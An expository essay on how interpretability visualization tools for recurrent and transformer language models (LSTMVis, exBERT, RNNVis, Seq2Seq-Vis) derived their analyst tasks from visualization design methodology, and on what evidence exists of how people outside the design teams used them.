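# What language-model interpretability tools were designed to do: their stated analyst tasks, where those came from, and how the tools were used

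## What a task analysis is and how to check one against later use

A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words in a text. Internally it works on long lists of numbers, which are set by training. No one decides in advance what these numbers should represent, and interpretability research tries to find out what they do represent. Over the past decade, researchers have built interactive programs that display the numbers next to the text and let an analyst search and compare them. A task analysis for such a program describes who will use it, what they want to find out, and which operations it must therefore support.

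Only some papers contain a task analysis. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool for recurrent networks, a kind of model then in common use for text. It names three groups of prospective users, sets out three goals, and derives five tasks, T1 to T5, from those goals. *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020) presents a tool for transformers, the architecture that displaced recurrent networks. It has a general statement of purpose, a tour of the interface and two sets of worked examples, one on the model BERT and one on GPT-2. It has no list of tasks, although Strobelt and Gehrmann had worked on LSTMVis and knew how to write one.

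The difference between stated and demonstrated tasks matters when checking a tool against its later use. The LSTMVis paper lists T3, matching a selected phrase to similar phrases, as a task the tool must support, so a reader can look for people outside the team who did it. The exBERT paper has only demonstrated tasks, which are operations the authors carry out in examples they chose. Such examples show that an operation is possible, but not whether anyone else needed it.

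### What the tools put on the screen

A recurrent network reads a text one symbol at a time. At each step it combines the new symbol with a vector (a list of numbers) from the previous step to produce a new vector. This is written h_t = RNN(x_t, h_{t−1}), where x_t is the symbol at step t and h_t is the hidden state at that step. Suppose a network reads the four characters (()) and one number in its hidden state takes the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. A person might read that number as a counter of open brackets, but would want to see the same behavior on many more strings before believing it. Strobelt and colleagues also use "hidden state" for a single number in the vector, so in their usage a network with 650 hidden states has one vector of 650 numbers at each position.

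Transformers instead keep a vector for every position in the text and update each one using the others. For each position, an attention head computes a set of weights that add up to one and determine how much each position contributes to the update. In "She sat in the garden", a head might put a weight of 0.8 on "garden" when it updates the vector at "in", and spread the remaining 0.2 over the other words. These figures are invented, but Hoover and colleagues report a head in BERT that links prepositions to their objects in roughly this way. The version of BERT they examined has twelve layers of twelve heads, which makes 144 heads to look through.

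Nobody can interpret a vector of several hundred numbers by eye, so nearest-neighbour search compares it with other vectors. One runs the model over a large body of text, stores the vector at every position, retrieves the stored vectors most similar to the one under study, and reads the passages they came from. If the fifty nearest neighbours all sit on verbs, the vector probably has something to do with verbs. A common measure of similarity, used by exBERT, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. With vectors of just two numbers, for example, if the word under study has the vector (3, 4), a stored word at (6, 8) points in the same direction and scores 1, the maximum, while a stored word at (4, −3) lies at right angles and scores 0. LSTMVis uses a different search for the same purpose. The analyst marks a phrase, and the program ranks other phrases by how many of the same numbers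 stay above a threshold.

### From a goal to a requirement

A goal is what an analyst wants to find out, stated in the language of her own work without mentioning a screen or software. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model keeps track of nested brackets.

Strobelt and colleagues explored this question with an artificial language of parentheses and digits, in which brackets nest at most four deep and each digit gives the depth at its position, as in 0(1(2)1)0. A network that predicts the digits well must carry some information about depth, but it is unclear whether a person can pick out the numbers that hold it. To find out, a researcher has to follow the hidden state along a string, mark a stretch whose depth she knows, and see which numbers stay high throughout it. She then has to find other stretches where the same numbers stay high and check those against the true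 depth. These operations are tasks, and none is specific to brackets, so a colleague who studies noun phrases or chord progressions in pop songs could perform the same ones.

A design requirement is a property the software must have for the tasks to be possible. The researcher picks a stretch of text by reading, so the text has to run along the axis of the plot. She compares the matches with the true depth, so the program has to accept a file of labels aligned with the text. The search has to discard most candidates before scoring any, because the stored text usually has more than a million positions.

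In the trial, the tool's designers selected the start of a stretch at depth four and found several numbers that stayed high there. The matches were other depth-four stretches of varying length. So the tasks were enough to reach the goal, at least for the designers, working on a language in which they already knew the answer.

Published lists often mix these levels. The fifth item on the LSTMVis list, a general interface that works with any recurrent model, is a requirement rather than something an analyst does. The word "task" makes the levels easy to confuse. In *A Nested Model for Visualization Design and Validation* (2009), Tamara Munzner pointed out that visualization researchers use it for anything from curing a disease to sorting a list. She proposed "problem" for a task described in the language of the user's field and "operation" for the abstract version. Her terms correspond roughly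 to goal and task.

### Why designers write tasks down

Munzner's paper gives the main reason. It divides visualization design into four levels, each of which takes its input from the one above. The designer first describes the problem and data in the users' own vocabulary, then translates that description into abstract operations and data types. Next she designs the display and its interactions, and finally she writes the algorithms. Each level can fail in a different way. Munzner summarizes failure at the first level as "they don't do that" and at the second as "you're showing them the wrong thing". At the third level the display does not work, and at the fourth the code is too slow.

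An error at a higher level affects every level below it. Munzner gives an example from the early web, when people complained of getting lost among linked pages. Several designers assumed that a map of the links would help. But users didn't need to see the huge link structure to find a page, and the maps gave them more to think about. A better drawing of the links would have had the same problem.

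*Design Study Methodology* (2012), a later paper by Sedlmair, Meyer and Munzner, describes a mistake that wasted more work. The paper draws on 21 of their own projects, of which they count at least three as failures. In one of these, PowerSetViewer, four researchers worked for two years. While they waited for the promised data, they built an elegant algorithm that could handle very large inputs. When real data came, they found that they had designed the algorithm for the wrong abstraction.

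"Design Study Methodology" defines a design study as a project in which visualization researchers analyse a real problem that domain experts face, build a system for it, validate the system and reflect on what they learned. The paper divides the work into nine stages, from reading the literature to writing the paper. It treats the description of the users' tasks as a contribution in its own right, because the description sets the requirements against which anyone can judge a design, including later researchers who propose a different solution to the same problem. This use of a task list matters most for interpretability tools, since it lets a critic say that a tool fails at what it was designed for, and not only that they didn't find it helpful.

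Tasks are also not much help without the goals behind them. Lam, Tory and Munzner's *Bridging From Goals to Tasks with Design Study Analysis Reports* describes an analyst who noticed a spike in failed airline transactions and traced it to one travel agent. An existing scheme for classifying tasks could encode her noticing the spike, but not her goal of finding the main cause of the failures. The three researchers had met the same difficulty when they tried to classify a recorded hour of data analysis line by line. They gave up, and succeeded only after identifying the goal behind each run of actions. A task-list entry such as "compare two vectors" also leaves out the goal. An analyst might compare vectors to find a bug or to test a claim about grammar, and a tool that served her well for one could be useless for the other.

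### Where task lists come from

A task list is a claim about people, and how far to believe it depends on how the designers arrived at it.

Observation is the most direct way to learn what analysts do with the tools they already have, including steps they would never think to mention. It cannot establish what they would do with a tool that does not yet exist, and silent observation also misses much of their current work. Sedlmair and colleagues tried sitting quietly in the background in one project and found it ineffective because so much of data analysis happens in the analyst's head. They had better results when they watched people at their own work and interrupted with questions.

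Interviews reveal reasoning that observation misses, but Munzner and Sedlmair et al. both warn that what users say they do only partly matches what they do. An interview is therefore good evidence of what someone finds frustrating or wants to know, but weaker evidence of the operations they perform.

Meetings are a looser category. A report of "discussions with experts" establishes that somebody voiced a need. It matters a great deal who the experts were, and papers do not always identify them. Sedlmair and colleagues single out the mistake of taking fellow tool builders for users. In their failed project WikeVis, an enthusiastic tool builder described the tasks of analysts whom the team was not allowed to meet. The team built a prototype from his vague description and made-up data, then abandoned the project after months of work. Interpretability carries the same risk, because many of the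 people a designer might consult build tools for looking inside models.

Designers can also take tasks from the literature, which covers a wider range of analyses than interviews could. Lam and colleagues started from 287 papers at one visualization conference and found 20 with a usable account of a real user analysing real data. They extracted 81 short reports of analysis from these and sorted them into nine goals. They acknowledge that papers report analyses that worked; only one of the 20 showed an analyst repeatedly failing to confirm his hypotheses. The papers also cannot be relied on to give the steps as they happened, so Lam and colleagues conclude that classifying the steps themselves requires logs or recordings of actual work. A list drawn from published interpretability findings would likewise include the operations that led to a result but omit the hours of work before it.

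A task analysis can also come from the designer's own experience. Researchers who study the insides of models often build tools for themselves, without interviewing other users first. They know the problem first-hand and notice at once when the tool doesn't help. Sedlmair and colleagues grant that one person can do strong work as both designer and domain expert, but they set that case aside, and their methods assume two parties who can correct each other. They also warn designers against becoming experts in the users' field, because experts eventually stop noticing their own needs. This seems to me a risk for people who design for themselves too, since someone who has performed a step a thousand times may forget to list it. A designer's own experience is evidence that at least one working researcher performs these tasks, but it is weak evidence of what researchers who work differently do.

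If a paper does not say how its authors arrived at the tasks, a reader cannot tell whether they asked anyone. The list may be excellent, but the reader has no grounds for assuming it applies to any particular analysts.

A task analysis can have several sources. Strobelt and colleagues identified their user groups in meetings with a language-processing group and a computational biology group, took their goals from discussions with deep learning experts, and worked out the tasks themselves during the design phase. The evidence from other people therefore concerns the users and the goals, but not the step from goals to tasks.

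When a task list was written matters as much as where it came from. Sedlmair and colleagues say that designers usually rewrite their abstractions while writing the paper, and they advise authors to present a logical argument instead of the order of events. A published list is therefore usually not the plan the designers started with. A late revision can be more accurate than the first draft, because the designers have by then watched people use some version of the tool. After feedback on the first LSTMVis prototype, for example, its designers added a second group of users to the one they had chosen. But if designers write down the tasks after building the tool, the list cannot count as a prediction, and its close fit with the tool is no evidence that the tasks were the right ones.

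### What counts as evidence of later use

Observed use is what people other than a tool's authors are recorded as doing with it. The records vary in how much detail they give about what those people did and why.

Server logs record almost every operation a user performs, but not the purpose. Lam and colleagues logged one person's session in Tableau Desktop, a commercial charting program, and obtained 341 commands with 328 screen captures. They had to send a questionnaire to learn what the session was for. The answers, along with a worksheet title in which the analyst had typed his finding, helped them infer that the first ten commands were a search for something noteworthy. The log also included quick comparisons that led nowhere, which published papers leave out. Similarly, a log from an interpretability tool might show that someone ran the same search on twenty phrases, but not whether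 that person was a researcher testing a hypothesis or a lecturer preparing a class.

Feature requests come from people who have used a tool enough to notice something missing. Several online users of LSTMVis asked for rows of annotations under the text they were selecting from, and its developers added them. Such a request is good evidence that users wanted an operation the design did not yet support. The evidence is incomplete, however, because satisfied users and those who gave up both tend not to make requests.

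Published studies that used the tool show what an operation was used for, if they describe what was done. Many say only that the authors "used" a tool. Published papers also omit failed attempts, for the reasons Lam and colleagues give.

User studies need the most careful reading, because the term covers very different things. In a laboratory study, the experimenters assign the tasks and measure time and errors. This tests the display but, as Munzner stresses, it cannot test whether the tasks were the right ones, since the participants did what they were told. Testing the tasks requires watching intended users do their own work with the tool, preferably over a long period. Munzner considered such field studies far too rare. If the data are real but the developers made the findings themselves, Sedlmair and colleagues call the result a "usage scenario" rather than a case study. By that standard,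 the "case studies" of BERT and GPT-2 in the exBERT paper are usage scenarios. Praise from collaborators is also weak evidence, because people who have worked closely with a designer are likely to be kind about the design.

Authors often report repository stars, page views and citations, which are easy to count but do not record what anyone did with a tool. The LSTMVis team reported that their page had about 19,500 views after 300 days, but only about 10 per cent of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those kept to the datasets from the introductory video. The views therefore mostly measured curiosity, and much of the activity in the demonstration repeated what the team had already covered. Some 400 people had starred the code, which takes one click. More than 95 had copied the repository, which suggests that they intended to change something but does not show what. Citations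 can also concern a tool's design rather than its use. The exBERT paper cites earlier work by Strobelt and colleagues as the inspiration for its search and for an argument against heat maps, but neither citation means that anyone analysed a model with the earlier tools.

Even a good record of use can be hard to interpret when it disagrees with the task list. Munzner calls adoption a weak signal because many well-designed tools are never taken up and some poor ones are, though she values it for showing what people choose to do. If a tool goes unused because it is slow or awkward, the problem is at the lower levels of her model, and the tasks remain untested. Use that departs from the list is also ambiguous. Sedlmair and colleagues consider it common, and even a sign of success, for experts to change their tasks after a new tool changes how they see the problem. Users can also lose interest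 for unrelated reasons. One of the group's own tools, Constellation, was meant for computational linguists who moved on to other research questions before the programmers had finished it.

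## LSTMVis: tasks for reading the hidden states of recurrent networks, 2016–2018

The LSTMVis task list can be tested fairly cleanly against how people used the tool, because the list was published first. In June 2016 Strobelt and colleagues posted a preprint, *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*, which listed the tasks and linked to a working version of the tool. They tracked public use of the tool for 300 days and reported the results in a 2017 revision. The journal version appeared in 2018. They had already built seven prototypes by the time of the preprint, so the list can be treated as a claim about what people would want to do with the finished tool, but not as a plan for its design.

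### Users, goals and tasks

In the 2017 version, Strobelt and colleagues sort people who work with recurrent networks into three roles. An architect develops new kinds of network, or adapts existing ones, and wants to know how the variants differ internally. A trainer applies a known architecture to data from a field she knows well. An end user works with the output of a finished model and may never have trained one. The team had met with two research groups to identify its users. The language-processing group seems to have been closer to the architects, and the computational biology group to the trainers.

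The team designed the first prototype for architects, which fits their question of what information a recurrent network captures in its hidden states. Someone who only wants good predictions about proteins or contracts has less reason to ask that question. Feedback on the prototype led the team to add trainers as intended users. They left end users for future work, and suggested that simplified views might one day explain to them why a model behaved as it did in a specific case.

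None of this is in the first preprint, which mentions only "a series of discussions" and does not name the participants. The preprint already has the same three goals and five tasks, except that the fifth task is labeled TX instead of T5. So the team published the tasks first and the account of the users a year later. A reader cannot trace any single task to a need that a particular architect expressed, though the team may well have had architects in mind from the start. When the team added trainers, the number of tasks stayed at five.

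The first goal, G1, is to form a hypothesis about what the hidden states of a particular model capture. For this the analyst needs a first look at the values and a close reading of the text. G2 is to refine the hypothesis, or reject it, by finding other passages in which the hidden states behave in the same way. G3 is to compare models and datasets, so that the analyst learns early on whether an insight generalizes. Someone who suspects that a network keeps track of noun phrases would thus start from one noun phrase, look for similar passages, and then repeat the exercise on a second network or another kind of text. The preprint assigns each task to the goals it serves:

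| Task | What the analyst must be able to do | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | See the hidden states over time in their raw form | G1 |
| T2 | Filter them by selecting text and setting a threshold | G1, G2 |
| T3 | Match the selection to passages with a similar pattern of states | G2 |
| T4 | Align annotations, such as parts of speech, with the matches | G2, G3 |
| T5 | Use the same interface with any recurrent network and text-like dataset | G3 |

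LSTMVis offers little support for G3. T4 and T5 make comparison possible, but neither involves showing two models side by side. The analyst switches between layers and datasets from a panel at the top left and has to remember what the previous one looked like.

### From the tasks to the interface

For T1, Strobelt and colleagues began with a heat map, because researchers who published on recurrent networks already used them. A heat map colours the cells of a grid by value, here with the words running from left to right and the hidden states stacked vertically. They found that it worked poorly with large numbers of hidden states, and that colour was a poor way to show the values, which were the most important information in the display. The grid also suggested that neighbouring states, such as 17 and 18, were related, although the network makes no use of their order.

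Strobelt and colleagues replaced the grid with a line plot. The words run along the horizontal axis, and each hidden state is a line whose height shows its value. One intermediate version kept a heat map behind the lines to show where they crowded together, but the team later dropped it for clarity. The line plot addresses the grid's problems with colour and order but does less about the number of states. A network with 650 hidden states produces 650 lines that cross between every pair of words, and the team concedes that the full plot is hard to understand directly. In practice T1 depends on T2, because an analyst has to remove most of the lines before she can read the plot. Some of the same researchers later consulted users for another tool, Seq2Seq-Vis, and those users rejected the lines altogether.

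Their first attempt at T2 required the analyst to mark a range of values on the vertical axis at every word. A six-word phrase took six ranges, and she had to look at the lines instead of the text while setting them. In the final design, she drags across a phrase and sets one threshold for all its words. A hidden state is "on" if it stays at or above the threshold at every word of the phrase, and "off" otherwise. She can also require the state to be off at the word just before or just after the phrase. In the team's illustration, someone selects "a little prince" with a threshold of 0.3, raises it to 0.6 to reduce the number of states, and then removes those that were already on before the phrase or stayed on after it.

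Suppose a network has six hidden states, the phrase has two words and the threshold is 0.3. The filter selects states 2 (0.6, 0.4), 4 (0.3, 0.9) and 5 (0.5, 0.5) because their values are at or above the threshold at both words. State 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and state 6 falls from 0.7 to 0.2, so the filter excludes both. It also excludes state 3, which stays at −0.8, although that state may be responding to the phrase more strongly than any of the others.

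For T3, the program applies the same test to other stretches of text and compares the sets. It ranks candidates by how many states they share with the selection, and breaks ties in favour of the candidate with the fewest additional states. Suppose states 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 are on in range A, states 2, 4, 5 and 6 in range B, and states 2 and 4 in range C. A and B both share three states with the selection and C shares two. A has two additional states and B has one, so the order is B, A, C. C comes last even though it is the only range with no additional states, because the program uses additional states only to break ties.

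Without the tie-break, the program would not rank a complete noun phrase above a single word taken from it. A state must stay on for the whole of a range, so shortening the range can add states to the set but never remove any. Any single word inside a good match therefore shares at least as many states with the selection as the whole match does. The longer range wins the tie if fewer unrelated states stay on throughout it. The optional limits at either end also help by excluding ranges that start or stop in the wrong place.

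To save time, the program first discards ranges in which too few of the selected states are on. It then shows the best fifty matches with a histogram of their lengths, and the analyst can click a bar to keep only matches of that length.

The rule makes matches easy to explain, since a person can check by eye which states two passages share. But it also discards information, because it treats values of 0.31 and 0.95 the same and leaves out any state that encodes something as a large negative value, unless the analyst lowers the threshold so far that nearly every other state is selected too.

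T4 led to coloured strips beside the matches. The analyst supplies a file of labels, such as parts of speech, and the program colours each word in the matches by its label. If she selected a noun phrase and all fifty matches have the colour for noun phrases, she sees it at once. T4 is limited to properties that someone has already annotated, though the analyst can always read the matches herself.

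For T5, the team separated the display from the network, so LSTMVis never runs a model. The analyst runs the model in any software, exports the vectors to a file, and describes the file in a short configuration. The display only needs a series of vectors over time, so it works for any layer of any recurrent network, and in principle for anything else that produces such a series. However, the analyst cannot type in a new sentence to see how the network responds. The display also doesn't have to show what the network predicted, an omission some users later noticed.

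### What the authors demonstrated

The preprint contains three use cases, and the 2017 version has four. The simplest is the trial with nested brackets from the previous section. It demonstrates selection (T2) and also T1, since even the unfiltered plot showed that the states changed mainly at brackets. Strobelt and colleagues say the result confirmed what others had already found about recurrent networks and simple languages.

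The second use case comes closest to real research. The team trained a network with two layers and 650 hidden states on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that linguists have annotated for grammar. They trained it only to predict the next word, and wanted to know whether it had also learned to tell noun phrases from verb phrases. When they selected "a very marked improvement" (T2) and required the states to turn off at the end, the matches (T3) were all noun phrases, most of them with a different first word. When they selected "has invited" without that requirement, they got verb phrases of various lengths. Coloured labels for the phrase types made both results visible (T4).

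Strobelt and colleagues say that matches to noun phrases were almost entirely noun phrases, but they do not count them or compare them with a random sample. Newspaper text is full of noun phrases, so a random selection of passages would also contain many of them. The verb-phrase matches are more convincing for this reason. Strobelt and colleagues do not claim that the matches prove anything, and write that "the tool itself cannot confirm or deny this type of hypothesis".

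They checked it outside the tool by computing the set of "on" states for every noun phrase and verb phrase in the annotated text. They treated each set as a vector and plotted the vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. The noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups. This is much better evidence than a page of matches because it uses all the phrases, not just those someone selected. None of the five tasks covers this check, although it reuses the on/off rule from T2.

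The authors are not quite consistent about whether the tool can confirm or deny a hypothesis. They write in the definition of T3 that a matched phrase should help to "support or reject a hypothesis", and in the conclusion they mention verifying hypotheses with annotations. I take their statement that the tool can do neither as their considered view, since they acted on it. An analyst can certainly use LSTMVis to reject a hypothesis, for instance when the matches to a noun phrase have nothing in common, but it is harder to tell when she has seen enough to accept one.

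In another use case, the team trained a network on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Single states were often meaningful here. A state would turn on at the start of a common progression and stay on until the progression resolved, even when songs stretched or varied it. The team had rarely found such states in text, apart from ones that tracked quotation marks, brackets and commas. The example demonstrates T1 and T2, and also T5 because chords are not words. The 2017 version adds a use case with genomic data, which extends T5 to sequences that no one can read like a sentence. Annotations (T4) matter more there because the analyst can no longer judge a match by its meaning.

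No use case in the preprint compares two networks on the same question, so G3 remained the least tested goal. The use cases cover several kinds of data, but they compare datasets only in a loose sense. All of them were also produced by people with inside knowledge of the tool, so evidence that anyone else wanted these operations has to come from the public release.

### The 300 days after release

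Strobelt and colleagues modelled their study of the release on a method that Shneiderman and Plaisant proposed in *Strategies for Evaluating Information Visualization Tools* (2006). Shneiderman and Plaisant argue that short laboratory experiments cannot show whether a tool helps with creative work, in which discoveries are rare and users don't know beforehand what they will ask. They propose "multi-dimensional in-depth long-term case studies" instead. In such a study, researchers find three to five expert users who have their own problems to solve, and record how these users currently work. They agree on what would count as professional success, such as a submitted paper. They then train the users and visit them regularly for weeks or months. Between visits, the software logs what the users do, and the users record problems and insights in a notebook. The researchers encourage users to keep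 using other tools where those work better, so that nobody uses the new one out of politeness.

In Shneiderman and Plaisant's example, researchers followed five users of a data analysis tool for up to six weeks, about an hour a week. Two dropped out. The other three, a biologist, a statistician and a meteorologist, all made discoveries, including a link between a gene and body composition. Shneiderman and Plaisant's paper had been cited 560 times by November 2020, according to *Using MILC Studies for Evaluation*, a page from HCIL, the Maryland laboratory where the two worked.

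The LSTMVis study kept the long duration that Shneiderman and Plaisant recommend, but much less of the depth. Before the release, the team asked students to install the software and removed a step that had caused trouble. This follows Shneiderman and Plaisant's advice that a tool should be reliable before the study begins. The team then put up a web page with a video, an online demonstration and the source code. They collected statistics, comments on the page, requests on the code-sharing site GitHub and reactions at presentations. The larger studies that Shneiderman and Plaisant call for would involve watching dozens of people at work over months or years. A page counter covers many more people but records almost nothing about any of them.

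About 5,600 users came in the first week. Even if each loaded the page only once, that week accounts for more than a quarter of the 19,500 views over the 300 days, so much of the attention came around the time of the announcement. The few visitors who tried the demonstration found only networks that the team had trained, which may be one reason most of them tried only the examples in the video. Visitors with questions about their own networks first had to install the software and export their data.

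The comments and requests are more useful, because they led to changes. In the preprint, annotations appeared only in the lower half of the screen, beside the matches. The designers expected analysts to form a hypothesis by reading the text and then use the labels to check it. The table above reflects this assumption, since T4 serves G2 and G3 but not G1. Users also wanted the labels from the beginning, presumably to decide what to select, and the annotation tracks they had asked for went into the upper half, where the analyst makes her selection.

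Users also got the network's top predictions for the next word at each position. This addition departs further from the task list, since all five tasks concern the hidden states or the text, and none concerns the output. Those tasks may be enough for an architect interested in what the states represent. A trainer usually cares about a network because of its predictions, so a state that follows noun phrases is of little interest to her until she knows whether it affects the predictions. Seeing a prediction next to a state doesn't answer that question, but it shows her where to look. The third change, a way to zoom, made T1 easier for long passages but is little evidence of whether the designers had chosen the right tasks.

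The tool also drew some users the team had not planned for. Researchers with genomic data took an interest in it, which led to one of the four use cases. Biology doesn't appear in the first preprint, although a bioinformatician who trains a standard network on her own sequences fits the trainer role well. A high-school student wrote to the team about using LSTMVis to learn how recurrent networks work. The student had no hypothesis to refine and fit none of the three roles. In response, Strobelt and colleagues considered datasets and a blog post for learners.

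The LSTMVis team also cites two outside publications as documented uses. In *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning*, Evermann, Rehse and Fettke (2016) trained recurrent networks to predict the next step in a business process, using records of loan applications at a Dutch financial institution and of computer problems at Volvo Belgium. They treated each event as a word and each case as a sentence. They fit the LSTMVis team's description of trainers almost exactly, because they took a standard two-layer network from language processing and applied it to their own field. They worried about the common complaint that such a network contains no explicit model that a person can understand, and wanted to show what theirs had learned. One method was to have the network generate event sequences and check how well these fitted a process model that a separate program had derived from the real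 records. They also used LSTMVis to look at the network's hidden states directly.

The other publication, *Modeling Language Vagueness in Privacy Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Fella and Liao, 2016), used the tool in experiments on language variants and vagueness in website privacy policies, according to Strobelt and colleagues. Vagueness is harder to look for than nesting depth or noun phrases because it has no agreed set of labels. Searching for similar passages could be a reasonable way to explore it.

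Strobelt and colleagues give each of these papers one sentence and don't say which of the tool's operations either group used. By their account, both groups performed T5, if bringing one's own model and data to the tool counts as performing it. Selecting, matching and aligning annotations would be natural next steps, but the citations don't establish that either group took them. Strobelt and colleagues also mention a long article on deep learning in biology and medicine as a sign of growing interest, which is even weaker evidence that the tool was used.

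The release therefore supports T5 best, since people brought event logs, legal text and genomic sequences to the tool. The request for annotation tracks also supports T4. T3, the matching that sets LSTMVis apart from a static plot, has the weakest support from outside the team. A few interviews with people who had copied the code from GitHub might have resolved this, and Shneiderman and Plaisant's method requires such interviews.

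### RNNVis: requirements from two co-authors

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) drew up a different list for the same kind of network. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* presents their tool, RNNVis, which is for people who build and diagnose recurrent networks for text. Its five requirements, R1 to R5, are to explain what each hidden unit (the paper's term for a single hidden state) captures, give an overview of how information is distributed among all the units, show how the network processes a whole sentence, provide detailed statistics for single units, and let the analyst compare models.

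Ming and colleagues say more than Strobelt's team about where their requirements came from. They worked throughout with two experts, a deep learning researcher with industrial experience and a senior researcher in language understanding, and also reviewed the literature. They credit the experts with identifying the need to study whole sequences (R3) and suggesting detailed statistics (R4). R1 is based on a criticism of earlier tools, and therefore on the literature. They don't say where R2 and R5 came from.

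Both experts co-wrote the RNNVis paper. This gave the team steady access to people who know the subject, which many design projects lack, and it means the needs are at least real for two researchers. But the experts also had an interest in the tool's success and a say in its algorithms and visual design as well as its requirements. The RNNVis requirements are more closely linked to experts but draw on fewer people than the LSTMVis tasks, which that team worked out on its own after consulting two whole groups about their users.

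Ming and colleagues raised two objections to the LSTMVis preprint. The first was that its line plot doesn't scale to hundreds or thousands of hidden units. The second was that plotting raw values cannot explain what any unit does. They thought this because they had found that each word changes almost every unit and each unit responds to many words. This second objection applies to T1 itself, the task of visualizing hidden states in their raw form. It is somewhat unfair to LSTMVis as a whole, because T2 and T3 work with sets of states and don't require any single state to have a meaning.

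RNNVis replaces the raw values with averages. For each word, it measures how much a unit changes when the network reads that word, and takes the mean over all the word's occurrences. If "never" occurs three times and changes a unit by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the unit's expected response to "never" is 0.4. RNNVis uses the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative, to explain the unit. It then sorts units and words into matching groups, and draws the units as squares packed into "memory chips" and the words as word clouds. The analyst sees this summary before selecting anything, whereas in LSTMVis she needs a phrase to start from.

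The averages in RNNVis keep the negative responses that the LSTMVis threshold leaves out. In one network, Ming and colleagues found two units that both captured verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. A search for states above a threshold would tend to find only one of them. But averaging over all occurrences of a word hides the effect of context. RNNVis shows that effect in a separate display for sentences, where users can also type their own. One of the experts used it to compare "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" with the same clauses in reverse order, and saw that the network responded differently to "though". LSTMVis has no task for testing invented sentences.

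The same expert found a fault in the network, which classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Obvious words such as "worst" and "bad" were missing from the cloud of negative words, so the expert suspected that the network handled negative reviews less well. The team checked the data and found three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6 to 91.91 per cent, though they do not say whether they also rebalanced the test set. Finding a fault is a different goal from forming a hypothesis about grammar, and the expert could recognize this one because the tool showed the whole vocabulary on one screen, as R2 required.

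Ming and colleagues also evaluated the tool by interviewing four people from outside the project, two machine learning researchers and two graduate students. After an introduction, each person explored the networks from before and after the correction and guessed which performed better. All four guessed right, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen. The interviews show that newcomers could read the display after some instruction, although one at first mistook the memory chips for layers of the network.

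Ming and colleagues' interviews suggest that their design requirements, R1 to R5, were incomplete, although they conclude that their evaluation "verified the completeness of design requirements". The participants worked on a problem that the team had set, and when the team asked for suggestions, they named several things that the requirements leave out. Two wanted to follow the training process, with curves of the error over time. One wanted a simpler picture for presentations. Another asked to see the model's predictions alongside the sentence, a feature that LSTMVis also added after feedback from its users.

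## Seq2Seq-Vis: tasks for debugging translation models, 2018

With LSTMVis, an analyst cannot try out a new sentence or change anything inside the network. Two years after the first LSTMVis preprint, some of the same researchers published *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), a tool that allows both. It is for people who build sequence-to-sequence models, which turn one sequence into another, for example a German sentence into an English one or an article into a summary. The analyst starts from a wrong output and wants to know where in the model the mistake arose. Such mistakes can do real harm. Strobelt and colleagues mention a system that translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

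### The five stages

Strobelt and colleagues divide translation into five stages, S1 to S5. In the first, encoding, a neural network converts each word of the source sentence into a vector that also reflects the surrounding words. In the second, decoding, another network takes the translation so far and produces a vector for its latest word.

The third stage, attention, connects the two languages. The model scores each source word by taking the dot product of its vector with the decoder's vector, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one, usually by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, two source words that score 2 and 0 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The weights determine how much each source word contributes to the fourth stage, prediction, in which the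 model assigns a probability to every word in its target vocabulary, given the source sentence and the translation so far: p(y_{t+1} | x_{1:S}, y_{1:t}).

The fifth stage, beam search, keeps the best K partial translations at every step and drops the rest, because taking only the most probable word each time can lead to a bad sentence. Suppose a model gives "an" a probability of 0.5 and "a" 0.4, and the next word should be "journey". After "a", "journey" has a probability of 0.8, so "a journey" has a combined probability of 0.32. No word has a probability above 0.2 after "an", so any phrase starting with "an" reaches at most 0.10. With K = 2, beam search keeps both articles and finds "a journey".

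The tool follows these stages because each does a distinct job and produces output that a program can display. The encoder and decoder each work mainly within one language, attention links them, and the search evaluates whole sentences. The analyst can then ask which stage failed when a translation is wrong. Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the stages are hard to separate because all of them contribute to every translation. A short workshop version, *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (2018), groups errors more coarsely. A representation error lies in the encoder or decoder, an alignment error in the attention, and a decoding error in either the prediction or the search.

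### Goals by analogy with a rule-based system

The three goals come from how analysts debug older, rule-based translation systems. When such a system makes a mistake, an analyst can find the rule that misfired, look up the examples that led someone to write it, and try other inputs to confirm how it behaves. Strobelt and colleagues wanted an equivalent of each step for neural networks. G1 is to examine the model's decisions at every stage, G2 is to connect those decisions to samples from the training data, and G3 is to test alternative decisions. Strobelt gave a reporter the same account in November 2018, for VentureBeat's *IBM, Harvard develop tool to tackle black box problem in AI translation*. He compared the rules of an old system to a phone book in which a developer could look up the faulty entry, and said that the search for a replacement had driven the project's goal.

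The team then compiled five tasks from the goals:

| Task | What the tool must support | Goals | Main answer in the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Show all five stages in a common visual form | G1 | Linked words, prediction lists and search tree |
| T2 | Show how the vectors progress through a sentence | G1 | A path through a two-dimensional map |
| T3 | Explore vectors through their nearest neighbours in the training data | G2 | A list of similar training sentences |
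| T4 | Generate alternative decisions and compare them | G1, G3 | Forced words, edited attention, comparison mode |
| T5 | Offer one interface for many sequence-to-sequence problems | G1, G2, G3 | The same colours and controls throughout |

The analogy is good evidence of what people who maintained rule-based systems could do, and it makes a reasonable case that developers of neural networks would miss having that ability. But it doesn't show how those developers debug. Someone who trains a translation model might collect more data or train a larger model without ever studying an individual sentence.

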